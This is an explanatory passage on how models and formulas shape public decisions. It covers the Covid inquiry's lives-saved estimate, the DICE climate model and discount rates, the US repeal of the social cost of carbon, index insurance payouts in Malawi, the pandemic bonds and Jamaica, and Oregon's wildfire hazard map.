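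Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, objected that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which had reviewed the 2020 exam models, partly agreed. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, published in February 2026, it criticised the summary for overstating how certain the 23,000 figure was. It also found that the summary had wrongly mentioned only an earlier lockdown when explaining the figure. Ferguson confirmed that he had modelled both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March starting a week earlier.

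Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are 1,000 new infections on 9 March. Daily infections double every three and a half days if the government does nothing, and every seven days once it advises people to stay apart. They fall after a lockdown.

| New infections a day | Actual timing | Both steps a week earlier | Lockdown alone a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 1,000 | 1,000 (advice starts) | 1,000 |
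| 16 March | 4,000 (advice starts) | 2,000 (lockdown) | 4,000 (lockdown) |
| 23 March | 8,000 (lockdown) | falling | falling |

Moving both the voluntary measures and the lockdown earlier lowers the peak by three-quarters, while moving only the lockdown lowers it by half. The real difference may be larger or smaller, but a lockdown on 16 March without a preceding week of voluntary measures would probably have saved fewer than the modelled 23,000 lives.

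In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the full report used "estimated" and "could have". He also pointed out that Ferguson's paper had not made the timing of the voluntary measures clear. The inquiry introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries but kept its conclusion, based on all its evidence, that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives. The Office for Statistics Regulation had not challenged that conclusion.

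The inquiry's figures also allow a rough check on Report 9. If 23,000 is 48 per cent of first-wave deaths, about 48,000 people died in England by 1 July 2020. For the strictest package in the two-year runs described above, Report 9 projected 39,000 deaths in all of Great Britain. Imperial's projections for a country under restrictions therefore look too low, although critics remember its work as alarmist.

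### How DICE finds an "optimal" warming

Nordhaus's model is called DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. It is an optimisation model, so the software itself searches for the best path of emissions, whereas epidemic modellers compared policies they had chosen in advance.

Its objective is total human well-being over several centuries. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set out the equations in a draft of the latest version. Leaving out some detail, the software maximises this sum over all future periods:

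W = sum of L × U(c) ÷ (1 + δ)ᵗ

L is the world's population, c is consumption per person, U(c) is the well-being a person gets from it, and t is the number of years from now. δ (delta) is the rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later.

The world economy produces goods, and producing them emits greenhouse gases. The gases build up and warm the planet, and warming destroys part of later output. If T is the warming in degrees Celsius since 1765, the share of output lost each year is:

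damage = 0.003467 × T²

This gives a loss of 1.4 per cent at 2 °C and 3.1 per cent at 3 °C. Cutting emissions also costs money. If m is the share of emissions that the world eliminates, the cost in 2020 as a share of output is:

cost = 0.109 × m^2.6

Eliminating half of emissions would have cost about 1.8 per cent of output and eliminating all of them about 10.9 per cent, so the last cuts are by far the most expensive. DICE assumes that cuts become cheaper over time. The software increases the cuts until avoiding one more tonne would cost more than the future damage from that tonne, valued in today's money. Economists call that damage the social cost of carbon.

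In the 2023 draft, this "optimal" path led to 2.7 °C of warming in 2100, compared with a projected 3.8 °C under the policies of the time. It put the social cost of carbon at $53 a tonne in 2020, when emitters around the world paid an average of about $6. Governments could not have been obeying DICE, because they were doing much less than even its fairly lenient optimum required. They had not adopted that optimum as a target either; in the 2015 Paris agreement they aimed for well below 2 °C.

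### What a future dollar is worth

Most of the cost of cutting emissions falls now and most of the benefit comes decades later, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, which converts future money into today's. Economists usually derive it from this rule:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the yearly discount rate on goods and money.
- δ is the discount on later well-being from the formula for W.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.
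- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

The 2023 draft used a δ of 1 per cent and an η of 1.5. With growth of 2 per cent, r is 1 + 1.5 × 2, or 4 per cent.

To convert future damage into today's money, economists divide it by 1 plus the annual discount rate, once for each year of delay. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $138 billion today at a rate of 2 per cent ($1 trillion ÷ 1.02¹⁰⁰) and $7.6 billion at 5 per cent. The table shows this calculation alongside the results Barrage and Nordhaus got when they ran DICE with different fixed rates.

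| Discount rate | $1 trillion in 100 years, today | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $429 | 1.85 °C |
| 2% | $138 billion | $170 | 2.22 °C |
| 3% | $52 billion | $87 | 2.62 °C |
| 4% | $20 billion | $51 | 2.88 °C |
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $33 | 3.03 °C |

The same software with the same climate science can support a warming target below 2 °C or one above 3 °C depending on the discount rate, so whoever chooses that rate determines much of the result.

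### Why the optimum fell

In the 2016 version of DICE, optimal warming in 2100 was roughly 3.5 °C, the top of the range The Intercept gave for Nordhaus's models. According to Mirova's *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the optimum fell to 2.6 °C in the published 2023 version, slightly below the draft's figure.

The largest change that Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) described in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* was to the damage formula. Newer studies raised the expected loss from 3 °C of warming from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of output. Barrage and Nordhaus added 1 per cent of output for tipping points, such as melting ice sheets, and another 0.5 per cent for what they judged the studies had missed. These two additions nearly doubled the estimated damage. The draft also lowered the average discount rate for this century from 4.2 to 3.9 per cent and let the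 software cut emissions of methane and other gases as well as industrial carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus had not yet worked out how much each change contributed.

They also renamed the result from "optimal" to "cost-benefit optimal", to distinguish it from approaches that aim to avoid dangerous thresholds. They described its assumption that every country would take part and charge the same carbon price as extremely optimistic.

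### The objections of Stern, Pindyck and others

Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, objected on ethical grounds to giving later generations less weight merely because of when they are born. His review set δ at 0.1 per cent, just enough to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, r comes to 1.4 per cent, and the $1 trillion of damage is worth about $250 billion today.

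Nordhaus replies that discount rates should match what people and markets actually do. If other investments earn 4 per cent, a society that spends its money on climate projects earning 1.4 per cent leaves its descendants poorer than it could have. This is a good argument if the money goes into those other investments and the proceeds reach the people whom the climate harms, but no government has set up a fund to do this.

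Barrage and Nordhaus wrote that their approach is not a defense of the fairness of existing conditions, and compared it to that of a marine biologist who does not judge "the eating habits of whales or minnows". The comparison fits only the forecasting part of DICE, because the model also calculates what policy ought to be. The same paper calls δ and η "normative parameters".

DICE also treats the world as a single economy. If a disaster halved the income of a country that produces 0.1 per cent of world output, the model would count a loss of 0.05 per cent of world output, the same as for a barely noticeable slowdown in a rich country. Critics who care about who suffers can reasonably object to this whatever the discount rate.

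The empirical objection mainly concerns the damage formula. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that such formulas have almost no basis in theory or data, and that the models' apparent precision hides this. He was particularly concerned about catastrophes, which are unlikely and hard to estimate but could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, told The Intercept that Nordhaus's projections were "wildly wrong".

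The paper on the 2023 version acknowledges that damages are the most uncertain part of the economics and warns against using its damage formula for warming above 4 °C. The studies behind the formula generally omit extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species. The paper also reports a test of a formula with about three times the damage, based on work by other economists, which lowered the optimal warming in 2100 to 1.93 °C. Someone can therefore accept the whole method and still reject 2.6 °C as the optimum.

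### Refusing to do the sum

Defenders of these calculations reply that a government can't avoid the trade-off by declining to calculate it. Suppose a proposed rule for power stations would cost $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevents. Rejecting the rule implies that a tonne does less than $100 of damage, and adopting it implies that a tonne does at least that much, unless other benefits or costs determined the decision. Without a published figure, nobody can check whether the government used the same value for the next rule, or challenge the value itself. A local council also puts an unstated value on land and homes when it stops maintaining a sea wall.

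The case for publishing an estimate is strong, but it does not justify false precision. In 2022 *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* gave a central value of $185 a tonne and a range from $44 to $413. A rule costing $100 a tonne would pass at the central value and fail at the bottom of the range. Pindyck still wanted governments to price carbon, but he preferred asking experts openly how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so that people could see the guesses.

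### The United States drops the figure

American agencies have used the social cost of carbon to assess regulations since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). This is where a model came closest to settling policy, because agencies used its output directly in the cost-benefit calculations for individual rules. The official value was $51 a tonne in 2022, and it rose to $190 under President Biden. A rule that cost $100 for each tonne of emissions avoided would have failed a cost-benefit test at the old value but passed at the new one. The value changed partly because scientists had revised their estimates and partly because officials had chosen a different discount rate.

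President Trump ordered a review on his first day back in office in January 2025 and disbanded the group of agencies that had maintained the estimate. Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, carried out the order in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, which repeated the president's claim that the calculation had "a poor basis in empirical science" and was politicised. Lisa Friedman reported that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate and that Clark also questioned whether human activity was changing the climate.

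Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that agencies may now put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it. Argus Media reported that Clark expected "few to none" of their decisions to qualify. When a decision does qualify, agencies must do only the legal minimum and count only damage within the United States, unless the law requires more. Counting only domestic damage leaves out most of the harm from carbon dioxide, because it warms the whole planet.

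Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped introduce the measure, told Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. Clark's complaint about uncertainty has some merit, since the values range from $44 to $413, but all of them are above zero. An agency that counts the cost of a rule but leaves out the damage is in effect valuing that damage at zero.

In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the vehicle emission limits based on it. The EPA argued that it had never had legal authority to set those limits. It also argued that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate by 2100, according to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding*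 (2026).

The second argument is itself a conditional projection, and whether an effect is "material" depends on how the effect is valued. In DICE, warming of 3.01 °C instead of 3 °C costs an extra 0.02 per cent of output. The 2023 draft projects world output of $774 trillion in 2100, so that extra hundredth of a degree would cost about $160 billion that year, before discounting. By 1 October 2026 the EPA had also issued a partial repeal of carbon limits for fossil-fuel power stations, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*.

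The EPA has applied similar reasoning to ordinary air pollution. In January 2026 it stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, though it still counts the cost to industry, according to Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. The agency said the old figures gave a false sense of precision and that it still considers health. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) defended the change as less drastic than critics claimed, because the Clean Air Act does not require the EPA to compare industry's costs with health benefits in dollars. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under Biden, told Hirji that the EPA could have published a range of estimates, as it had before.

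## Automatic payouts for epidemics, drought and storms

Some governments have signed insurance contracts that use a formula to determine whether they get money in a disaster. Under this arrangement, called index insurance, the insurer pays when a measured quantity, the index, crosses a threshold that both sides agreed in advance, and nobody visits to assess the damage. The index might be a season's rainfall, the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane or the number of confirmed deaths from a virus.

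After a disaster, poor countries usually have to appeal for aid and wait. Erikson (2019) noted in *Global health futures?*, a study of the World Bank's pandemic bonds, that fewer than half of donors typically honour their pledges. An index payment depends on data that both sides can check within days or weeks, so they have little to haggle over. Exaggerating losses doesn't increase the payment, and a donor can't withhold it from a government it dislikes.

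Some of this insurance takes the form of catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and collect interest on it. If the index crosses the threshold, some or all of their money goes to the insured country. Otherwise they get it back when the bond matures.

The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the formula's payout won't match the loss people suffer. A hypothetical policy pays a district $1 million if less than 300 mm of rain falls between sowing and harvest.

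| District | Rain | Harvest lost | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 240 mm | 60% | $1 million | Correct |
| Bor | 330 mm | 50% | None | Loss without payment |
| Cala | 280 mm | 5% | $1 million | Payment without loss |
| Dun | 450 mm | 0% | None | Correct |

Most of Bor's rain fell in two storms, and the maize dried out between them. Cala had less rain, but it fell evenly. Raising the threshold to 350 mm would pay Bor, but it would also pay for more good harvests in other years, so the premium would go up. Lowering it to 250 mm would avoid the needless payment to Cala but still leave Bor with nothing. Cala is unlikely to complain about being paid, which is one reason nearly all the well-known failures involve people who got no money.

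### How Malawi's drought disappeared

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union, offers governments drought insurance through an affiliated company. Its model, Africa RiskView, works in four steps:

1. It takes satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period.
2. It compares the available water with what a chosen "reference crop" needs while it grows.
3. Where the shortfall is worse than normal, it uses fixed information about the population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected.
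4. It converts that number into the cost of helping them.

Malawi paid $4.7 million to insure its 2015–16 season. The policy would pay only if the model counted more than 1.39 million people affected, at a response cost above $58.58 million. Jonathan Reeves of the charity ActionAid UK calculated from ARC's data that it then covered about 27 per cent of the excess, up to a maximum of $30 million:

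payout = 0.27 × (modelled cost − $58.58 million)

The rains failed across most of Malawi, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May a committee of Malawian officials, working with United Nations agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model used to decide payouts put the number at 20,594, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017). It placed all of them in two central districts, although field surveys had found the worst hunger in the south. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May and start distributing food by August, but it received nothing.

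The two figures measured slightly different things. The committee counted everyone who would run short of food, including people still suffering from the previous year's floods and drought. The model was meant to isolate the effect of one season's poor rain, and it left out the rise in food prices that followed. But these differences could hardly explain why the committee's figure was more than 300 times the model's.

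### Ninety-day maize

ARC found that the satellite readings agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges. ARC and researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources then surveyed households. African Risk Capacity (2016) reported that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model was set up for varieties that take 120 to 140. Reeves understood from the Lilongwe research that the fast-ripening maize made up about 60 per cent of the crop.

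A 30-day dry spell takes up a third of the season for maize that matures in 90 days, but less than a quarter for maize that takes 130. Slower maize can also recover if rain comes later, and the timing of the rain in 2016 was particularly bad for the faster kind. With the right crop in the model, the estimated number of people affected rose to about 2 million and the payout to $8.1 million. That payout implies a modelled cost of about $88.6 million, because 0.27 × (88.6 − 58.6) = 8.1.

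The crop was the decisive error but not the only weakness. Reeves drew on a closed-door presentation in which ARC discussed the model's limits. The model defined normal rainfall as the median of the previous five seasons, most of which had been drier than the long-term average, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry. Under this definition, a run of droughts would make the next one harder to detect, when families had the least left to fall back on. ARC called the result a "perfect storm" of inaccuracies that all erred in the same direction.

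### Who overruled the model

Malawi's officials could see the hunger but had no power to override the figure. ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a refusal, and accounts differ on how it reversed its decision. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that ARC's staff had turned down a request for a review, so the government had to take its case to ARC's board. In September the finance minister said, according to a newspaper, that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggests they had bargained. ARC denied negotiating and said it had only agreed to change the reference crop in the policy.

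In either case, the insurer itself had to reverse the result by issuing an amended policy. It announced the payout on 14 November 2016, six months after the hunger assessment, and Malawi received the money in January 2017. Germany, one of ARC's main funders, had publicly warned in early November against setting a precedent for negotiating payouts after a country failed to meet the agreed conditions.

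Reeves opposed this kind of insurance altogether, and ARC rejected his report's findings, VOA reported. But ARC confirmed in its own statement that it had refused to pay, that the model had assumed the wrong crop, and that the policy was amended. It also placed some responsibility on Malawi, which had helped to tailor the model. ARC said the data needed to spot the change in crops had not been available at the time. But the government and its donors had been urging farmers to plant the faster maize, so someone could have asked whether they had switched.

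The formula clearly counted for more here than what people on the spot could see. Even a perfect formula would have helped only a little, because the policy could pay at most $30 million, and Malawi and the UN put the cost of the response at $395 million. The $8.1 million payout covered about 2 per cent of that.

Malawi did not renew the policy for the following season. It later bought ARC cover again and received $11.2 million in August 2024 after another drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

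### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when aid arrived slowly. Donors funded its "cash window", which a steering body could spend at its discretion. A larger "insurance window" could pay out up to $425 million from investors, three-quarters of it through bonds sold in 2017.

Investors wanted precise conditions. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

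- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 per cent of cases
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

These rules involved no machine learning. People wrote every threshold into a 386-page prospectus, and the Bank agreed to be bound by them.

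The conditions for Ebola were similar. The insurance would pay $45 million after 250 deaths, $90 million after 750 and $150 million after 2,500, but again only if at least 20 people had died in a second country. An outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018, and by late July 2019 it had killed about 1,700 people there but only a few across the border in Uganda. The bonds paid nothing, though they would have owed $90 million if 20 people had died in Uganda and the outbreak had grown fast enough.

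Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told Reuters reporter Strohecker that the Bank had structured the bonds to cover cross-border events. André Rzym, a portfolio manager whose industry invests in such bonds, argued in BusinessLIVE's *Complex triggering mechanism of ‘Ebola bonds’ slows ability to stem outbreak* (2019) that the two-country rule protected the fund from inappropriate use. Both described the contract fairly, but the rule suited the facility's purpose badly, because the Bank had wanted to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics and the bonds could not pay until people had died of the disease in two countries. An appraisal of pandemic financing, *The devil’s in the detail*, adds that officials may have missed some deaths in Uganda.

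The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had also promised much more than the contract provided. Erikson quotes him telling an audience in 2017 that money would go out "with the first case" of Ebola.

Congo did get help from the cash window, whose steering body approved $11.4 million for an outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the next one. The window could send money within days of a decision, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility Pays Out Additional US$30 Million* (2019). In the later outbreak, officials using their discretion acted faster than the automatic rule.

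### Seventeen weeks for Covid

China reported the new coronavirus on 31 December 2019. AIR Worldwide announced on 17 April 2020 that the pandemic had met every condition for a payout. On 27 April, nearly 17 weeks after China's report, the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 poor countries. Agencies did not finish transferring the money until the end of September.

The sum was less than half of the $425 million because the bonds came in two classes. Investors in the riskier class lost all $150 million of their cover. Those in the safer class, worth $275 million, could lose only 16.67 per cent to a coronavirus, as Artemis, a trade publication, explained:

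$150 million + 0.1667 × $275 million = $195.84 million

The Bank pointed out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 per cent of the reported world total, when the insurance triggered. By that measure, the money came early. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection replied in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so other measures would have signalled a severe crisis much sooner. Low counts may also reflect a lack of testing.

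Meenan traced much of the delay to the growth rule. Early case counts fluctuate, and 12 weeks of data gave AIR a steadier picture. Its calculation added another two weeks to the delay. He warned that the bonds might easily have paid nothing even for Covid if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

A wait of that length can be very expensive. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's estimate of the monthly cost of an effective response rose from $5 million to $490 million in about four months, according to the Center for Global Development.

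The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. That was partly luck, since a pandemic arrived within the bonds' three-year life. Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, had estimated that the insurance cost about $39 million a year for an expected benefit of $20 million. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake".

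In June 2020 the Bank shelved plans for a second bond sale. It let the insurance lapse in July and closed the facility in April 2021.

### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond that gave Jamaica $150 million of cover. Payment depended on a hurricane's path and central pressure, as reported by the US National Hurricane Center. Lower central pressure usually means stronger winds. Path and pressure data are available almost immediately, but they don't show how many roofs the wind tore off or how much rain fell.

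Hurricane Beryl damaged homes and farms in Jamaica in July 2024 but did not meet the payout conditions of the country's catastrophe bond, so the bond paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025 and triggered the full $150 million payout. The World Bank (2025) announced the payout on 7 November, after AIR Worldwide had checked the storm's data. Jamaica was due to get the money by 1 December, according to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*.

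The lack of a payout after Beryl is easier to defend as an insurance decision, though people who lost their homes might reasonably call it a failure. Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025) explains that Jamaica had bought the bond for only the most extreme storms, on top of other layers of insurance. The government also relies on budget reserves and on credit arranged in advance. Malawi, by contrast, bought its policy for just the kind of drought it then suffered, and the model failed to detect it.

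Jamaica chose to continue its hurricane cover. In May 2026 the World Bank (2026) sold a new bond that provides $200 million of cover until 2030. Investors offered more money than the Bank first sought.

### Rare disasters and regular ones

The price of cover depends heavily on how often the buyer expects to claim. The table compares the yearly cost of the three schemes. For Jamaica, it uses the 6.75 per cent a year that investors in the new bond receive for taking on the hurricane risk.

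| Insurance | Cost per year | Maximum payout | Cost per $100 of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, drought, 2015–16 | $4.7 million | $30 million | $15.70 |
| Pandemics, 2017–20 | $35.7 million | $425 million | $8.40 |
| Jamaica, hurricanes, 2026–30 | $13.5 million | $200 million | $6.75 |

Malawi's policy cost the most because ARC designed it to pay about once in five years. Two economists, Daniel Clarke and Ruth Hill, wrote a cost-benefit analysis at ARC's request. According to Reeves, they found that a government would do better to keep the premiums if a policy pays out more often than once in six years. They assumed that ARC would spend $1.50 for each dollar it paid out, and a later analysis put the cost at $2.

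Even if both formulas had worked perfectly, the Jamaican bond would be a better use of insurance than the Malawian policy. A government can save for a drought that comes every five years, but not easily for a storm like Melissa, which might arrive in the first year of saving.

Malawi's officials told Reeves that they had advised against buying the insurance. They had entered the talks believing the World Bank would pay the premium. When it did not, those in charge still followed the advice of the Bank and rich countries that Malawi needed insurance.

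### Paying before the disaster

Standard drought insurance pays at the end of the season, when families may already have sold their animals or cut back on meals. With support from the UN, ARC has designed a product for Malawi and Zambia that pays when forecasts predict a drought. According to Capacity4dev, a European Commission website, it complements the end-of-season cover and is meant to fund early steps such as helping people find other sources of income.

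A forecast adds another source of error, because the drought may never come. False alarms are worth tolerating if early help does enough good. Suppose a dollar spent before a drought does as much good as three dollars spent after it, and a dollar spent on a false alarm does none. A government that waits still has its dollar for the next drought. One that acts on the forecast gets, on average:

3 × the chance that the forecast is right

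Acting early is better whenever that chance is above one in three, so a forecast could be wrong more often than right and still be worth following. Cash also does some good in a false alarm, because poor families can still use it. But the calculation depends on the threefold benefit, which is a made-up figure, and the real benefit is hard to measure. A series of false alarms could also use up the money before the real drought.

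*Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*, a report published by Tufts University, used an economic model to assess the costs and benefits of the Malawian and Zambian product before it was in use. Its results are therefore projections, and the report proposes a way to check them against later outcomes.

Machine learning may improve such forecasts, including those for floods, where a few days' notice lets people move animals and food. More accurate forecasts would reduce false alarms and missed disasters, but they would not have corrected the mistake about Malawi's maize. That mistake was about how rainfall affects hunger, which somebody has to check on the ground.

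### Keeping some money for judgement

The simplest safeguard is a reserve, often called a basis-risk fund, for cases the formula misses. Reeves wrote that schemes insuring individual farmers had found such a fund essential, along with a process for reviewing refusals. ARC had neither, and told him it had not expected basis risk to be a problem for a whole country.

Insurers have a reason to resist letting governments contest a refused payout, because investors would charge more for the uncertainty and the haggling that index insurance was meant to end would return. Germany's worry about precedent was reasonable on those grounds. Keeping the reserve separate from the insurance avoids most of the problem, since investors know exactly when they will lose money and officials can still respond to a disaster that the index misses. The pandemic facility had this structure, although its cash window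 was small.

Such a reserve also limits favouritism if its managers can add a payment but never block one that the formula has triggered. But governments have to fill the reserve in advance, and in years without a disaster it is an obvious target for budget cuts. The pandemic facility's backers had planned to top up the cash window every year but never did.

Human checks can also delay money after the formula has triggered a payout. ARC releases funds only once it has approved a government's plan for spending them. This protects against waste, but two of ARC's first three payouts missed its target of reaching affected communities within 120 days. Governments can shorten the wait by agreeing the plan before a disaster and setting up a way to pay people directly, as Togo did through mobile phones.

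Malawi needed to check the model much earlier. Before each season, officials could have asked a sample of farmers what they planted and changed the reference crop before anyone knew whether the rains would fail. After the harvest, they could have compared the model's count with the food-aid assessment and sent any large gap to an independent panel with a deadline of a few weeks. The gap was already clear in May 2016, when the model's count was 20,594 people, the assessment's was 6.5 million, and a payout could still have bought food for August.

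## Hazard maps in Oregon and coastal planning in Wales

Malawi's drought model failed to detect hunger that people there could see. Homeowners in Oregon complained instead that a statewide fire map overstated their risk, putting their land in the most dangerous class even if they had cleared the brush around their houses. In Wales, planners concluded that public money could not protect the village of Fairbourne from the sea forever. Officials in both places applied regional estimates to particular homes. Neither decision came from machine learning, although Oregon's modellers used one machine-learning product to locate irrigated fields.

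### Oregon's law of 2021

In September 2020, wildfires burned more than 1.2 million acres of Oregon and destroyed about 5,000 homes and businesses, according to the *Senate Bill 85 Report* (2026) by the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation, the state's insurance regulator. The following year, the legislature passed Senate Bill 762 with support from both parties. The law required the Department of Forestry and Oregon State University to assign every property in the state one of five wildfire risk classes, based on weather, climate, topography and vegetation.

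A high hazard classification brought requirements only in the "wildland-urban interface", where buildings are in or near wild vegetation. Owners there would have to maintain defensible space, a buffer with little flammable material around a building. ABC News' *Oregon Legislature repeals contested wildfire hazard map* reported that new houses would need fire-resistant features, as would existing houses if their owners made certain upgrades.

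### Ten thousand simulated fire seasons

Dunn and McEvoy (2025), in *Technical Guide*, describe how they and other scientists at the university made the map with Pyrologix, a company that models fires. The company simulated at least 10,000 possible fire seasons, using local weather, terrain, vegetation and records of past fires. The share of seasons in which fire reached a spot gave the yearly chance of fire there. A second simulation estimated how fiercely the spot would burn under 216 combinations of wind speed, wind direction and dryness. Pyrologix converted the flame lengths into an intensity score from 0 to 100, and the university's scientists multiplied the two results for each square of 30 metres by 30:

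hazard = yearly chance of fire × intensity score

Suppose fire reaches Gail's house in 50 of the 10,000 seasons, a yearly chance of 0.005, and the intensity score there is 40. Her hazard value is 0.005 × 40, or 0.2. The scientists averaged these values across each tax lot, the unit of land used for property tax. They classed lots above 0.137872 as high hazard and lots at or below 0.001911 as low, so Gail's lot is high hazard.

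The scientists had set these cut-offs by ranking about 793,000 buildings in the interface and classing the top tenth as high hazard. "High" therefore meant worse than most other places in Oregon, and nobody had first decided how much danger justified a legal duty. A place with the maximum intensity score would have rated as high hazard even with only one fire every 700 years.

Owners could not easily check such a figure against experience. A place with a 1 in 200 chance of fire each year has a 90 per cent chance of having no fire in any 20-year period. Even if Gail has never seen a fire near her house, the estimate could still be right. Over a 30-year mortgage, her chance of at least one fire would be about 14 per cent.

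### Why clearing brush did not change the class

If Gail cut back her trees and fitted a metal roof, her property's hazard class would stay the same. The Oregon Department of Forestry's *Wildfire Hazard Map Contested Case Appeals FAQ* confirmed that neither defensible space nor fire-resistant materials affected it. Andy McEvoy, one of the modellers, told The Skanner that the map was meant to show the environmental hazard around a property. Fireproofing makes a house more likely to survive a wildfire but doesn't make a wildfire there less likely, just as a house on stilts is still on a flood plain.

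The distinction is sound, and the law left the modellers little choice, since it limited them to four environmental factors. Nobody had the data to estimate the risk to each building either. The modellers would have had to map each building's defensible space and fire-resistant features, according to an explanation published by the State of Oregon. The Oregon State Fire Marshal's *Oregon marks five years of Fire Adapted Oregon and Response Ready Oregon* reports that trained assessors have completed 6,539 inspections of defensible space in five years. At that pace, they would need about 80 years to visit the roughly 106,000 lots on which the final map imposed duties.

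An owner who had already done the main work required in a high-hazard zone would have had little left to do. But she still got a letter stating that her home was in such a zone, and the record didn't show the work she had done. The state could have let owners add inspection results to the record without changing any hazard values.

Owners also complained that neighbouring lots had different classes. To reduce these differences, the scientists averaged the values over blocks of 20 by 20 squares (600 by 600 metres). This made the map look less arbitrary, but it also made the condition of any one lot matter less. Gail's lot covers four of the 400 squares in her block. If hers scored zero and the other 396 each scored 0.2, the average would be 0.198, which is still high.

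Farmers fared better because, after many complaints in 2022, the scientists gave irrigated fields a yearly chance of fire of 0.0001 and an intensity of 10. The product, 0.001, is well within the low hazard class. The scientists reapplied these values after the averaging so that small farms would keep them.

The scientists used IrrMapper, a machine-learning product, to find irrigated fields. It wrongly showed dry patches inside orchards in Hood River County and missed irrigated hayfields on wetlands in Baker County. County planners noticed both errors. They knew, for example, that orchards do not have random dry patches. In response, the scientists corrected both types of error across the state.

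### Two maps and a repeal

Oregon published the map twice and abandoned it twice.

| | First map | Revised map |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 June 2022 | 7 January 2025 |
| Classes | 5 | 3 |
| Lots facing duties | about 120,000 | about 106,000 |
| Appeals | nearly 2,200 | 644 by 19 February |
| End | withdrawn, August 2022 | repealed, July 2025 |

The forestry department reviewed the first map in a document for the Oregon Legislature in December 2022. The map had put 170,000 lots in the high or extreme class, but about 50,000 of them were outside the wildland-urban interface and so not subject to any requirements. Of the lots inside the interface, about 88,000 had a building. The department received about 3,000 phone calls in five weeks and moved one public meeting online partly because of a safety threat. Of the appeals, 28 per cent were made on the grounds that the land was irrigated,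 and 21 per cent on the grounds that the owner already had defensible space or a fire-resistant building.

Owners appealed the classification of only about 1.3 per cent of the lots in the top two classes. That is weak evidence that the other owners agreed with their class, because the department withdrew the map while people were still filing. OPB's *Swamped by public outcry, Oregon withdraws controversial wildfire risk map* (2022) reported 750 appeals, with a backlog, when the withdrawal was announced. The withdrawal cancelled the classes, so the department no longer had to decide the appeals, but it read them all and used them to plan changes.

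In 2023 the legislature renamed the risk map a hazard map, cut the number of classes to three and required more consultation. Officials then held nine meetings with county representatives and six open houses. The revised map reduced the number of lots subject to requirements by around 14,000, as Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported, but complaints resumed within weeks.

Owners had 60 days to appeal at no charge. They could dispute how the state had applied the four environmental factors, whether their property was in the interface, or whether officials had followed the required process. An independent office would arrange a hearing, the state forester would issue a final order, and the owner could challenge that order in court. But the department would not inspect the property, so an owner who thought the vegetation data were wrong had to prove it with her own evidence.

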